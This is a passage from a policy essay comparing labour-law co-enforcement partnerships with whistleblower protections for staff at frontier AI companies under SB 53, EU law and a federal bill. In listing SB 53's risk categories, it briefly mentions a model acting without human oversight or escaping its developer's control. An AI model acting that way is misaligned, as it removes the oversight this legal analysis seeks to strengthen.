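*Introduction to Co-Enforcement* (Round, Fine and Felsen, 2023) sets out what worker organisations can do at each stage of a case, from teaching workers the law to checking that the employer pays. A case against Yank Sing, a San Francisco restaurant, shows how this work begins.

The organisation first has to gain the workers' trust. According to Fine, the Chinese Progressive Association, a community group with a city contract, spent more than a year visiting Yank Sing's staff at home and meeting them one at a time. More than ninety workers who had refused to talk to government investigators then filed claims.

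The worker organisation then helps gather evidence. Employers who underpay often falsify their payroll, as Yank Sing did, so investigators need another record of who worked when. The organisation can help workers reconstruct their hours and ask them whether the employer's documents are accurate. Yank Sing eventually agreed to pay about $4 million, and kitchen staff received between $30,000 and $60,000 each.

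An organisation that hears from workers at many firms can also tell the agency which of those firms to inspect. Julie Su, who became California's labour commissioner in 2011, told Fine that investigators used to find targets in the yellow pages and through internet searches. Worker organisations could tell investigators where the violations were and how employers hid them. Before a visit, organisers told investigators which workers to ask for.

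Cases can last for years, and witnesses move house or change jobs. The Economic Policy Institute's *Power in partnership* describes how worker organisations stay in touch with them, warn the labour agency if an employer retaliates, and help it find people who are owed money. A dismissed worker may also need food or housing, which the agency isn't set up to provide. In return, the organisation needs news of the case. If the agency tells it nothing, the organisation loses credibility with the workers it persuaded to come forward.

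After a settlement, the organisation can visit the workplace and ask workers whether they have received their money and whether conditions have changed. The Economic Policy Institute considers this follow-up less developed than other parts of co-enforcement, because organisations often do it informally and without pay. It could fill a gap found by the OSHA audit described earlier, in which cases were closed without proof that the employer had fixed the hazard. Workers on the site could have told the agency whether the hazard was still there.

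The agency keeps the power to inspect workplaces, impose fines and order employers to produce records, but workers can also sue with the help of a legal charity. In the earlier example of the weakened classifier, an organisation that AI staff trusted could tell a regulator which test results and access logs to request, and later ask the same staff whether the repair had lasted.

### The first three cases

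Fine and Gordon based their 2010 proposal for formal partnerships on three case studies. According to Patel and Fisk, these covered the enforcement of prevailing wages (minimum pay rates for public construction) in Los Angeles, the city's janitorial industry, and wage enforcement in New York.

In the janitorial case, a team from the California labour commissioner's office worked with a watchdog funded jointly by unionised janitors and their employers. The employers had a commercial reason to take part, because a rival that underpays its janitors can undercut them. According to the Economic Policy Institute's account of the findings, the watchdog showed investigators the schemes behind the violations, and the investigators began to pursue violators much more aggressively. An AI developer that keeps its commitments might likewise want a regulator to catch competitors that don't.

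New York's state labour department launched the Wage Watch programme in January 2009. Make the Road New York's *Labor Department Initiative Empowers Ordinary People* describes formal partnerships between the department and community groups, modelled partly on Neighborhood Watch. Several groups in New York City and Long Island were to test the programme for six months before the department opened it to the rest of the state.

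### Austin, Los Angeles and San Francisco

Fine later compared three longer partnerships. In Austin, Texas, the Workers Defense Project, a membership organisation, began working with the police in 2002 to treat some unpaid wages as theft. The organisation calculates the debt and sends the employer a demand letter and a police memo explaining the law. If the employer doesn't pay within ten days, the police can seek an arrest warrant. A detective who spent 20–30% of her time on these cases said the organisation had done most of the investigative work.

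The Workers Defense Project also signed an agreement with OSHA in 2010. Two years later its members surveyed building sites, told the agency about dangerous ones, and helped it find workers to interview. The members soon learned to hold back minor complaints, because OSHA had few inspectors and had to investigate everything they sent. This screening would help with the mistaken and trivial complaints that GAO's interviewees described, provided the organisation can tell which hazards are serious.

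The Austin city council added leverage by withholding approval from several large construction projects until the companies accepted higher standards and outside monitoring. Apple agreed to these terms for a $300 million project. By the summer of 2016 the standards covered six projects worth close to $1 billion, with more than 10,000 workers. The monitors are former construction workers, and the organisation charges developers a fee for their work. The fees could make the scheme last, but they also give the monitor a reason to keep developers happy. The auditors that AI companies hire under the White House Accord will have the same conflict of interest.

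The Los Angeles case began in 2008, when unions and community groups formed a campaign called CLEAN to improve conditions for the county's roughly 18,000 car wash workers. State inspectors had found that two-thirds of the car washes they visited were breaking labour law. CLEAN first focused on two brothers who owned four car washes. The city attorney brought a criminal case, and in 2010 a court sentenced the brothers to a year in prison and ordered them to pay $1.25 million to 54 workers. CLEAN then wrote to every car wash owner in Los Angeles about the sentences to deter them from breaking the law.

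The state labour agency had previously refused to work with advocates, but under Su it gave CLEAN the names and addresses of workers to contact, interviewed people at a worker center, and reported on the progress of cases. Workers at both union and non-union car washes told Fine about improvements, including time clocks, protective gloves and pay by cheque instead of cash.

CLEAN also wanted to unionise the industry, and enforcement helped it do so. A later state law raised the bond required of each car wash from $15,000 to $150,000, but exempted businesses with a union contract. Close to forty car washes then became union shops. Supporters could argue that a union continues to monitor a workplace after the inspectors leave. But an owner could reasonably object that the state was using safety and wage law to recruit union members, a danger that critics of tripartism raise.

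Since 2007, San Francisco's labour standards office has paid a group of community organisations to educate workers and bring in complaints. Its contracts forbid them to recruit members, raise funds or organise workplaces as part of that work. Despite these restrictions, relations between the office and the groups were difficult. Some investigators thought that paying the groups compromised the office's neutrality, or that the groups submitted weak cases. The groups complained that investigators dismissed cases too quickly and stopped sharing information after meeting the worker. In 2014 the two sides agreed on new contract terms that required each group to resolve or refer at least five complaints a quarter, and the office appointed more sympathetic staff as liaisons. Both sides later reported that relations had improved.

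The table uses Fine's figures for the back wages and interest that the San Francisco office collected. The last two columns split each total by the share that came from the groups' complaints.

| Fiscal year | Total collected | Groups' share | From groups' complaints | From other cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | $728,329 | 20% | $0.15 million | $0.58 million |
| 2012–13 | $1,802,003 | 39% | $0.70 million | $1.10 million |
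| 2013–14 | $2,488,200 | 56% | $1.39 million | $1.09 million |
| 2014–15 | $4,527,758 | 85% | $3.85 million | $0.68 million |

Nearly all the growth came from the groups' complaints. However, a single settlement as large as Yank Sing's could account for most of a year's total, and some of these workers might have complained without help. The money recovered also can't show whether fewer employers were breaking the law.

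California's statewide results need similar caution. In 2016 the labour commissioner's office began a partnership with worker organisations that covers eight low-wage industries. Round and colleagues report that the back wages the office assessed per investigation rose from $1,402 in 2010 to $93,434 in 2020–21, and that the office credits the partnership. But the comparison starts six years before the partnership, and Su had already changed how the office chose cases. An agency can also raise its average by taking on fewer, larger cases. Assessing wages is also easier than collecting them. In 2008 the state collected only 53% of the fines it had imposed on car washes.

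### What the cases can establish

Fine concludes that co-enforcement lasts longest when the agency and the worker organisation each recognise that the other can do things it cannot, the partnership concentrates on one industry, and it has strong political support. It usually also needs a formal agreement and steady funding to sustain its results. A partnership on frontier AI would concentrate on one industry from the start, but mutual recognition and political support would depend on the officials and organisations involved.

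These conditions are plausible, but the evidence for them is limited because, as Fine acknowledges, the early research deliberately selected successful examples. Her later project commissioned six more case studies designed to trace causes, and the article presents three of them. Democratic politicians supported all three partnerships.

Suppose that twenty cities had tried co-enforcement and fifteen had given up. A close study of three survivors could explain how they recovered wages but would not reveal the fifteen failures. Some of the failed partnerships might also have focused on a single industry and had political support, which would mean that those conditions are not enough for success. To estimate an average effect, researchers would need to follow all the cities that tried co-enforcement and compare them with similar ones that didn't. The Economic Policy Institute still lists the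 effect of co-enforcement on employers' behaviour as a subject for future research.

Amengual (2014), in *Pathways to Enforcement*, compared different parts of Argentina to see how inspectors enforce the law when their agencies are short of resources and politicians interfere. One senior official told him, "I went looking for allies" (MIT News, *Bringing the law to the factory*). Amengual did not recommend the same tactics for every country. Amengual and Fine (2017), in *Co‐enforcing Labor standards*, compared an Argentine case with an American one and argued that worker organisations contribute something distinctive in both. Since the two countries' institutions are so different, co-enforcement probably doesn't depend on features unique to American labour law, though two chosen cases can't show how often it works.

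### Lost support and unstable funding

New York's Wage Watch quickly became a political liability for its founder, the state labour commissioner Patricia Smith. In 2009 President Obama nominated her as the US Labor Department's chief lawyer. Smith told senators that the groups would help with education and would not investigate employers. Republican aides then obtained internal memos about the programme, and concerns about it held up her nomination, according to The Washington Times (2009). In a document, the ranking Republican on the Senate HELP Committee, which oversees labour policy, accused her of giving inaccurate testimony. She had said that her own staff created the programme, but the senator alleged that a union organiser and an activist group had designed it with them. The Senate confirmed her in 2010, but the episode gave other officials a reason to avoid such partnerships. A published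 contract stating what the groups could and couldn't do, as in San Francisco, would have left less to dispute.

Agencies often worry that such partnerships will make them look biased. Su answered that her office was not neutral between employers who obeyed the law and those who broke it. That fairly describes enforcement once a violation is clear, but it is less convincing while investigators are still deciding whether one occurred, as an AI regulator often would be.

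Funding is also a problem. Among Fine's cases, only San Francisco paid its partners directly to support enforcement. CLEAN depended heavily on unions, and its supporters wondered how long that money would last. Round and colleagues found that cities provided most of the public funding for co-enforcement. In 2023, Seattle gave its partners $1.5 million a year and Chicago gave a single organisation $100,000. Funding in Los Angeles varied between about $100,000 and $500,000 a year, which makes it hard for an organisation to keep experienced staff. A July 2025 report to the Los Angeles city council (City of Los Angeles, 2025) cited budget constraints on enforcement and recommended exploring a partnership with the county.

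Grants can also cost more to administer than they are worth. The former director of Make the Road New York told the Economic Policy Institute that paperwork made this true of OSHA's training grants. Governments could fund grants from penalties or from a fee on industries with many violations, which would avoid an annual fight over the budget. But a fund that depends on penalties shrinks when companies comply, even though monitoring is still necessary.

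### Who may accompany an OSHA inspector

US law lets a representative of the employees accompany an OSHA inspector around a workplace. Unions and business groups have fought for years over whether the representative at a non-union workplace can be an outsider, such as a union organiser or community advocate.

Under President Obama, OSHA issued an interpretation letter that allowed union representatives to accompany its inspectors at non-union workplaces. A small-business federation sued in September 2016, arguing that the law didn't permit this and that OSHA should have gone through the formal process for making rules. In 2017 a federal court in Texas refused to dismiss the case. The first Trump administration then stopped defending the policy and rescinded it, as Haynes Boone's *OSHA's Union Walk Around Rule Rescinded by OSHA* explains.

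In April 2024 the Biden administration restored the practice, this time as a formal regulation. Employees can choose an outside representative whether or not they have a union. The inspector must first decide that the person is "reasonably necessary" to an effective and thorough inspection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New OSHA Walkaround Rule Set for May 31*. An interpreter or someone who knows the machinery might meet that test.

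According to Associated Builders and Contractors' *Worker Walkaround Representative Designation Process*, the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued on 21 May, ten days before the rule took effect. They argued that Congress gave the right only to employees, apart from occasional experts, and that admitting organisers takes the employer's property without compensation. In OSHA's *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, the government replied that the statute allows the rule, that the rule takes nobody's property, and that the groups lacked standing to sue. Worker organisations add that outsiders bring technical knowledge and help frightened workers speak, and that an employer can seek redress if a representative uses the visit to recruit.

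The rule was in force in 2025, but Bloomberg Government's *States Caught in Crosshairs of Biden-Era Worker Inspection Suit* reported that the plaintiffs were asking the court to strike it down and that the National Association of Manufacturers had asked the new labour secretary, Lori Chavez-DeRemer, to rescind it. So its survival depended partly on an administration that had withdrawn the earlier version. A legislature that wanted AI staff to be able to bring an outside expert to an inspection would do better to guarantee this in the statute than to rely on an agency rule.

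### The Bangladesh Accord

Worker organisations can also get enforceable promises from companies by contract. The best-known example is the Bangladesh Accord on Fire and Building Safety, which clothing companies signed in May 2013, after the Rana Plaza collapse, with Bangladeshi unions and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. More than 200 companies eventually joined, and the agreement covered about 1,600 factories with some two million workers. Unions and companies had equal numbers of seats on its steering committee, and the International Labour Organization supplied a neutral chair.

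Engineers working for the Accord inspected each factory for fire, electrical and structural dangers and published their reports. The factory then had to make repairs by set dates. The clothing companies had to make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs, and to stop buying from any factory that refused to make them. Workers could complain to the Accord's own staff, and could refuse to enter a building they had good reason to think unsafe.

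The unions could also enforce the companies' side of the agreement. If the steering committee couldn't settle a dispute, a union could take a company to binding arbitration and ask a national court to enforce the award. The rival Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, whose committee programme Boudreau studied, gave unions no such power.

In 2016 the global federations brought two arbitration cases at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They alleged that two clothing companies had failed to make suppliers repair factories on time or to help pay for the repairs. Both companies settled, and one agreed in January 2018 to pay $2.3 million, most of it for repairs at more than 150 factories. Arbitration was evidently a real threat, but the cases took over a year and the companies' names stayed secret, so the public could not hold them to account.

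By the Accord's own count, by 2018 factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards found in its first inspections, though many missed their deadlines. The repairs included expensive structural work, which the committees in Boudreau's trial did not speed up. Some of this might have happened anyway, because the government and the Alliance were also pressing for safer buildings, and there is no comparison group to show how much. Still, the large sums that companies and factories spent suggest that a contract backed by inspections can achieve more than advice from a committee.

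Factory owners complained that foreign companies demanded costly repairs while still pushing for low prices. The original agreement covered building safety but not wages, and it didn't reach factories that supplied only companies outside it. The most serious threat came from Bangladeshi politics, where owners and officials objected to a foreign body acting as a regulator. After a long court dispute, the Accord handed its local work to a new organisation, the RMG Sustainability Council, in June 2020. Some labour groups feared that enforcement would weaken because factory owners sit on the council's board alongside unions and clothing companies. A successor agreement in 2021 kept the companies' duties legally binding, and its signatories later extended the model to Pakistan and renewed the agreement in 2023.

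### The Fair Food Program

The Fair Food Program relies on the same threat of lost business, but workers' complaints play a larger part. The Coalition of Immokalee Workers, an organisation of Florida farmworkers, built the programme around tomato growing, and it has covered most of the state's tomato industry since 2011. The Fine project that studied Austin, Los Angeles and San Francisco also studied the coalition.

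Large buyers, including McDonald's and Walmart, sign binding agreements with the coalition. They pay a small premium on each pound of tomatoes, which growers pass on to workers, and agree not to buy from a participating grower that the programme has suspended. The growers accept a code of conduct covering wages, safety, sexual harassment and forced labour.

The coalition's members teach farmworkers about the code during paid working time. A separate body, the Fair Food Standards Council, runs a 24-hour complaint line and investigates the complaints. It also audits the farms by interviewing a large share of the workers and checking the payroll. The audits can find problems that nobody has reported, and the complaint line covers the months between audits. The code bans retaliation. A grower that won't correct a violation faces suspension and the loss of its largest customers. This penalty can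 take effect within a season, while a lawsuit over unpaid wages might take years.

The programme reports that the council handled well over a thousand complaints in the first six or seven seasons and that buyers paid more than $20 million in premiums. These figures show that workers used the system and that money reached the farms, but not how many violations remained. No randomised study has compared participating farms with others.

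The programme also protects workers only where enough buyers have signed. The fast-food chain Wendy's and the supermarket chain Publix refused to join for years despite public campaigns, so a grower outside the programme could still find large customers. Some labour advocates add that the coalition isn't a union and doesn't negotiate a general wage contract with growers. The threat to stop buying works best when the buyer can easily switch suppliers. A supermarket can get its tomatoes from another farm the same week, but a company that has built its products around one AI model may need months to replace it.

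## What law and company policy let AI insiders report

Customers who can't easily switch to another AI model have little power to enforce a developer's promises, so enforcement depends more on regulators and on staff who can tell them what has gone wrong. Those staff rely on a mix of state law, a European directive and their employers' own policies. These rules differ in whom they protect and in whether they let someone report a danger that breaks no law.

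### Two kinds of report under SB 53

California had a strong whistleblower law before SB 53. Section 1102.5 of its Labor Code bans employers from punishing an employee who reports a suspected violation of any law, either to a government agency or to someone in the company with the authority to deal with it. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research institute LawAI, calls this the most important existing protection for staff at frontier AI companies.

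SB 53 made the older law much more useful. Because a large developer that breaks its published framework now breaks state law, any of its employees can report the breach. They can also report a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, a missing transparency report or an incident that the company should have disclosed. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that employees had no legal protection for correcting a company's statements about its framework before SB 53, and that they are protected now only if they tell the authorities rather than the public.

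In the example of the weakened classifier, an engineer on an unrelated team who saw the test scores could report them to the state's Attorney General. The engineer would need reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken its framework, but not proof. The broken promise would have to be in the framework that the company published to comply with the Act. Anthropic's framework under the Act is separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

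A second kind of report concerns dangers that break no law, and here the protection is much narrower. The text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives it only to covered employees, those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. The risk must meet the Act's threshold (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident) and arise in one of three ways:

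- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it;
- the model escapes the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude some very serious dangers. LawAI's guide, which discusses an earlier draft of SB 53, gives the example of a model that gives terrorists excellent advice on conventional explosives. The final Act would not cover this example either, because conventional explosives are not on its list of weapons and a human would be directing the attack. A model that seemed likely to cause hundreds of deaths in separate accidents might not qualify either, since no single accident would pass the threshold.

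It is also unclear who counts as a covered employee. LawAI suggests that a court could include everyone who works on information security, or only the few members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. Employees have to guess whether they are covered before reporting, and a wrong guess can leave them unprotected. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law against corporate fraud, many because the complainant worked for a private subsidiary and not for the listed company itself.

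Contractors are not protected when they make either kind of report, although frontier developers often hire them to red-team and evaluate models. A contractor who worked full-time for one company for years could ask a court to treat the job as employment, but the court might refuse.

### The internal channel and the remedies

SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee who reported every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report. This should make it hard for a middle manager to suppress a report, but the Act does not require the directors to act on the reports.

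LawAI thinks all employees can probably use this channel to report violations, though the Act mentions only covered employees. It also found that a covered employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the internal channel, but needs reasonable cause for that belief to claim protection from retaliation. Someone who reports an honest but poorly founded worry, and whose identity then leaks, may have used the channel correctly and still have no claim under SB 53.

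Covered employees can also report directly to the Attorney General or a federal authority. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, finds it unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority and whether the Act means California's Attorney General or the federal one. The first doubt is reasonable, but the second seems unfounded because the Act requires the same Attorney General to report to California's legislature every year.

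An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, whereas only the Secretary of Labor can bring a case under section 11(c) of the federal workplace safety law. The employee has to show that reporting probably contributed to the dismissal or other punishment. The developer must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same if the employee had not reported. This makes it easier to deal with the difficulty of proving an employer's motive. A judge can also order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether refusing the order would discourage other staff from reporting.

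LawAI puts the state's own penalty for retaliation at up to $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its framework. A developer with revenue of $500 million a year takes in $10,000 about every eleven minutes, so any real deterrent has to come from lawsuits. LawAI expects employees who win to receive damages, but Luskin objects that SB 53 doesn't spell out back pay or compensation, which could lead to further litigation.

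Officials may also be unable to act on an employee's justified warning about a lawful but catastrophic danger. According to LawAI, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

From January 2027 the Attorney General must publish an annual summary of the covered employees' reports that the office has reviewed. The reports themselves are exempt from public records requests. The Chinese pollution trial suggests that someone needs to notice when a regulator ignores private complaints, and the summary partly meets that need. But the Act doesn't require the summary to include the number of reports still waiting for review or how long each review took.

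### A real advance or an illusion

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called its whistleblower section "a very bold new step" because it covers dangers that break no law. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, argued that the section gives a misleading impression of broad protection. Earlier drafts also covered contractors and board members. Amendments in early September 2025 restricted the protection to employees with safety responsibilities, and the maximum penalty for catastrophic incidents fell from $10 million to $1 million. An analysis for the California Legislature also lists the removal of contractors and the lower penalty.

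Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. He told the Public Press that AI companies feared for their trade secrets, and that if too many people were protected, some would abuse it. This is a weak reason to deny contractors protection when they report violations. SB 53 protects reports to the authorities and inside the company, but not leaks to a newspaper or a competitor. Federal law already lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer if their sole purpose is to report a suspected violation of law. That immunity, described in LawAI's guide, might not cover reports of a danger that breaks no law, so the worry about trade secrets is more serious for those reports.

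The Public Press is right that the protection for reporting lawful dangers is narrow and less novel than Wiener claimed. Federal laws on aviation, motor vehicles and railways already let employees and contractors report safety hazards, including lawful ones.

However, it goes too far in claiming that employees have to wait for harm unless they can predict a catastrophe. The Act's descriptions of past deaths and injuries are part of its definition of "critical safety incident", which helps determine who is a covered employee but doesn't limit what that person can report. Any employee can report a broken framework before it has hurt anyone. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a local campaign group, told the paper that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The Act requires reasonable cause, not proof. Even so, an engineer would struggle to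 judge whether a flaw might kill 40 people or 60, and only 60 would meet the Act's threshold.

In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, Ganz and Koch call the new rights unprecedented but object that the Act leaves employees to reveal specific dangers, because companies don't have to report the details of a risk until harm has occurred. Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that advises insiders and campaigns for stronger laws. In its survey of frontier lab employees, every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch don't say how many people answered, so the result may represent only a few. They also report that the Attorney General's office has announced it is hiring an AI expert.

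The strongest and least novel part of SB 53 makes companies' frameworks binding, which extends an old and fairly generous law to the promises in them. How useful this is depends on what the company chose to promise, since an employee can't report the breach of a commitment that isn't in the framework.

### The European Union, New York and Illinois

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects more kinds of people. It covers anyone who learned of a breach through work, including contractors, volunteers, shareholders and job applicants, and forbids retaliation against relatives who have a work connection to the same employer. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not protect family members, although spouses in the San Francisco area often both work in AI.

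The directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Someone who reports a breach needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. They can report to their employer or directly to the authorities, who must normally give feedback within three months. They can also go public if earlier reports brought no adequate response or if the danger to the public is imminent. SB 53 does not protect going public.

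In November 2025, the European AI Office opened its own reporting channel, where people can report anonymously and receive follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might use it if no US agency has the expertise to handle their concerns. An engineer in San Francisco could send the office information about a model sold in Europe, but might not be able to use European law to get their job back if they were fired for it.

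A report under the directive has to concern a breach of the rules, as under California's general law. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a danger would often be a breach.

New York's RAISE Act relies on the state's existing whistleblower law, which protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if nothing illegal has happened. LawAI adds that the law covers contractors and that a significant danger to even one person is enough. Illinois has a similar standard for all employees in the state, who need only a good faith belief. Both laws are better models than SB 53's catastrophic threshold, but most leading developers are headquartered in California, which limits how many of their staff can use these laws.

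| Law | Who has protection | What they can report if no law is broken |
|---|---|---|
| California's general law | All employees | Nothing |
| SB 53's additional protection | Covered employees | A danger from a catastrophic risk, above 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| EU directive | Almost anyone with a work connection | Nothing, but the AI Act makes many dangers unlawful |
| New York | Employees and contractors | A substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
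| Illinois | Employees | A substantial and specific danger to employees or to public health or safety |
| Federal bill, not enacted | Employees and contractors, current or former | A failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could allow theft |

### The federal bill

The United States has no general federal whistleblower law for private-sector workers. In May 2025, Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill for AI workers, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), with support from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report to a regulator, the Attorney General, a member of Congress or a person in their company with authority to act.

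Under the bill, they could report any violation of federal law connected with AI. They could also report a security lapse that might let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology, whether or not a theft had occurred. Finally, they could report a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want Congress to delete the words about an appropriate response. If those words stay, an employee would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company had dealt with it badly. Suppose an engineer reported the weakened classifier to a federal agency after the company had ordered a review that nobody expected to change anything. The company could argue that it had responded appropriately and that the law therefore did not protect the engineer. No other federal whistleblower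 law uses the phrase, so courts might take years to settle its meaning.

The bill also omits violations of state law. A developer that breaks its framework violates California law, but that breach alone does not violate federal law, so the bill would not protect the engineer for reporting it. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, still consider the bill the strongest federal proposal because its standard is much broader than SB 53's catastrophic threshold.

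A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court and ask for a jury if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. A worker who won would get the job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. Employers could not use contracts to remove these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration.

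The bill allows years for going to court, but workers have only 90 days to file the initial complaint, which follows the procedure of an aviation whistleblower law. That is still longer than the 30 days section 11(c) allows.

Double back pay might also cover far less than a senior researcher loses, because much of an AI employee's pay can be in shares they don't yet own. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to cover those shares explicitly and to ban retaliation through a worker's immigration status. The immigration ban fits Grittner and Johnson's finding that fear of deportation suppressed safety complaints. Their other proposals include a fine of up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each violation. For a company with revenue of $500 million, the maximum would be $5 million, or 500 times California's fine.

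Twenty-two groups wrote to the chairman of the Senate's health and labour committee to back the bill, according to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill was still in that committee in June 2026 with six cosponsors, only one of them a committee member, according to the tracking site Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

That month, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill, but *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) could still compare it only with the Senate committee's version. The amendment had therefore not yet become law.

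Other federal proposals could remove some of the protection California's employees already have. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. If the final text overrode SB 53's requirement that developers follow their frameworks, breaking one would no longer violate any state law, and employees would lose their right to report it under section 1102.5. Grassley's bill would not restore that right unless Congress also made frameworks binding under federal law.

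### What the companies' own policies cover

A company's internal policy can let staff report problems that the law doesn't cover. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff can anonymously report possible violations of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying it out. The company promised to investigate, protect the person who reported from retaliation and update the board on substantial cases. Reports about the officer's own conduct can go to a board member.

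OpenAI published its general *Raising Concerns Policy* in the same month. It gives staff an anonymous hotline and confirms that they can report to government agencies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework extends this to the framework itself, so any employee can report a possible violation or a problem with how the company applies it. OpenAI promised to investigate such reports and correct what it found, but the framework doesn't name who would do this.

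Under Google's code of conduct, Google DeepMind's staff can report breaches of the code, company policies or the law to a manager, the human resources department or a compliance team, or anonymously through a helpline. Google bans retaliation against any worker who reports, and its code also applies to temporary staff and contractors. But the code doesn't mention the company's Frontier Safety Framework, so an employee reporting a breach of the framework would have to argue that it counts as a company policy. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI can point to a clause that specifically covers breaches of their company's safety framework.

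Some promises may appear only in a company's voluntary framework and not in the version that SB 53 makes binding. The clauses at Anthropic and OpenAI let an employee report a breach of those promises internally without first working out whether the breach is illegal. But if the company ignored the report, the employee might have no legal way to make it investigate.

All three companies also investigate themselves. Anthropic's arrangement has the clearest conflict of interest, because the officer who receives reports also helps decide whether a model is safe enough to release. A complaint about a rushed test could go to the person who accepted the test's result. The exception for the officer's own conduct helps only if the employee knows that the officer was involved and is willing, in effect, to accuse them. The Fair Food Program avoids this problem by leaving investigations to a separate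 body.

### Evidence from 30 whistleblowers

Laws and policies like these help only if insiders decide to use them. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines what encouraged or discouraged earlier whistleblowers. Beri and Baker drew the cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and came from 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. They spent 1.5 to 3 hours on each case, filling in 58 items from interviews, news reports and academic sources. They give many results as ranges because some facts were unknown.

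At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and most of those were mid-level employees or executives. Half reported first to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually reported to someone outside it. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and 20–30% lost their jobs unfairly. At least 40% doubted that anyone would act on their report.

Everyone in the sample eventually reported, which limits what the study can show. At least 87% seem to have had a moral motive, but if the same was true of colleagues who stayed silent, moral conviction doesn't explain who speaks up. Beri and Baker recognise this limitation and used the little they could find about those colleagues. The cases are also famous, and a worker whose employer quietly fixed the problem would rarely appear on a list of notable whistleblowers. The sample may therefore exaggerate both retaliation and the need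 to report outside the organisation.

Beri and Baker cite a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers who could expect 15–25% of any money the government recovered, but whose main motives were still integrity, justice and altruism. Other research has found that whistleblowers tend to take their reports to more independent recipients as a case goes on. This is a reason to protect external reports as well as internal ones, as SB 53 and the federal bill both do.

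**Rewards.** Beri and Baker recommend paying whistleblowers a share of the penalty, following the example of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, which pays 10–30%. Their own cases are weak evidence for this, because only eight of the 30 involved any financial motive and only four used a procedure that could have paid a reward. A review of experiments provides better evidence. It found that rewards make people more likely to report, though the experiments had mixed results on whether money weakens moral motives.

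Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill offers a reward. If California paid the SEC's rates, the maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation would bring the whistleblower between $100,000 and $300,000. If one report in five led to that penalty, the expected reward would be between $20,000 and $60,000. In the earlier example, an engineer with a one-in-ten chance of losing a $300,000 job faced an expected cost of $30,000. If the engineer also stood to lose $2 million in shares, the expected cost would rise to $230,000. Beri and Baker therefore want AI whistleblowers to receive a higher share than the SEC pays, unless the penalties are large enough to make up for a lower share, but under SB 53's cap even the whole penalty would seldom be enough.

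A reward might also tempt people to submit false reports. Beri and Baker reply that false reports do little harm if investigators reject them. Rejected reports do little harm to the company's incentives, but reviewing them takes staff time.

Only four of the 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity, and the identities of two later became public. Beri and Baker don't take this to mean that anonymity is unimportant, since anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to become famous and many people in the sample were under great stress when they decided. They recommend reporting anonymously through a lawyer or a secure website. SB 53 requires large developers to have an internal anonymous channel, and the EU's AI Office offers an external one, but neither can hide the identity of someone on a very small team.

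**Staffing.** In the 2024 financial year, the SEC received about 24,980 tips and complaints and paid awards to 47 people. Critics cited by Beri and Baker say that only 30 to 50 employees sift the tips, which would mean about 500 or more each. An AI office would receive far fewer because it would oversee only a handful of companies, but it would have difficulty finding people who could tell a dangerous test result from a harmless one. The one expert California's Attorney General planned to hire would be a start, but one person could not both assess the technical evidence and keep in touch with everyone who reported.

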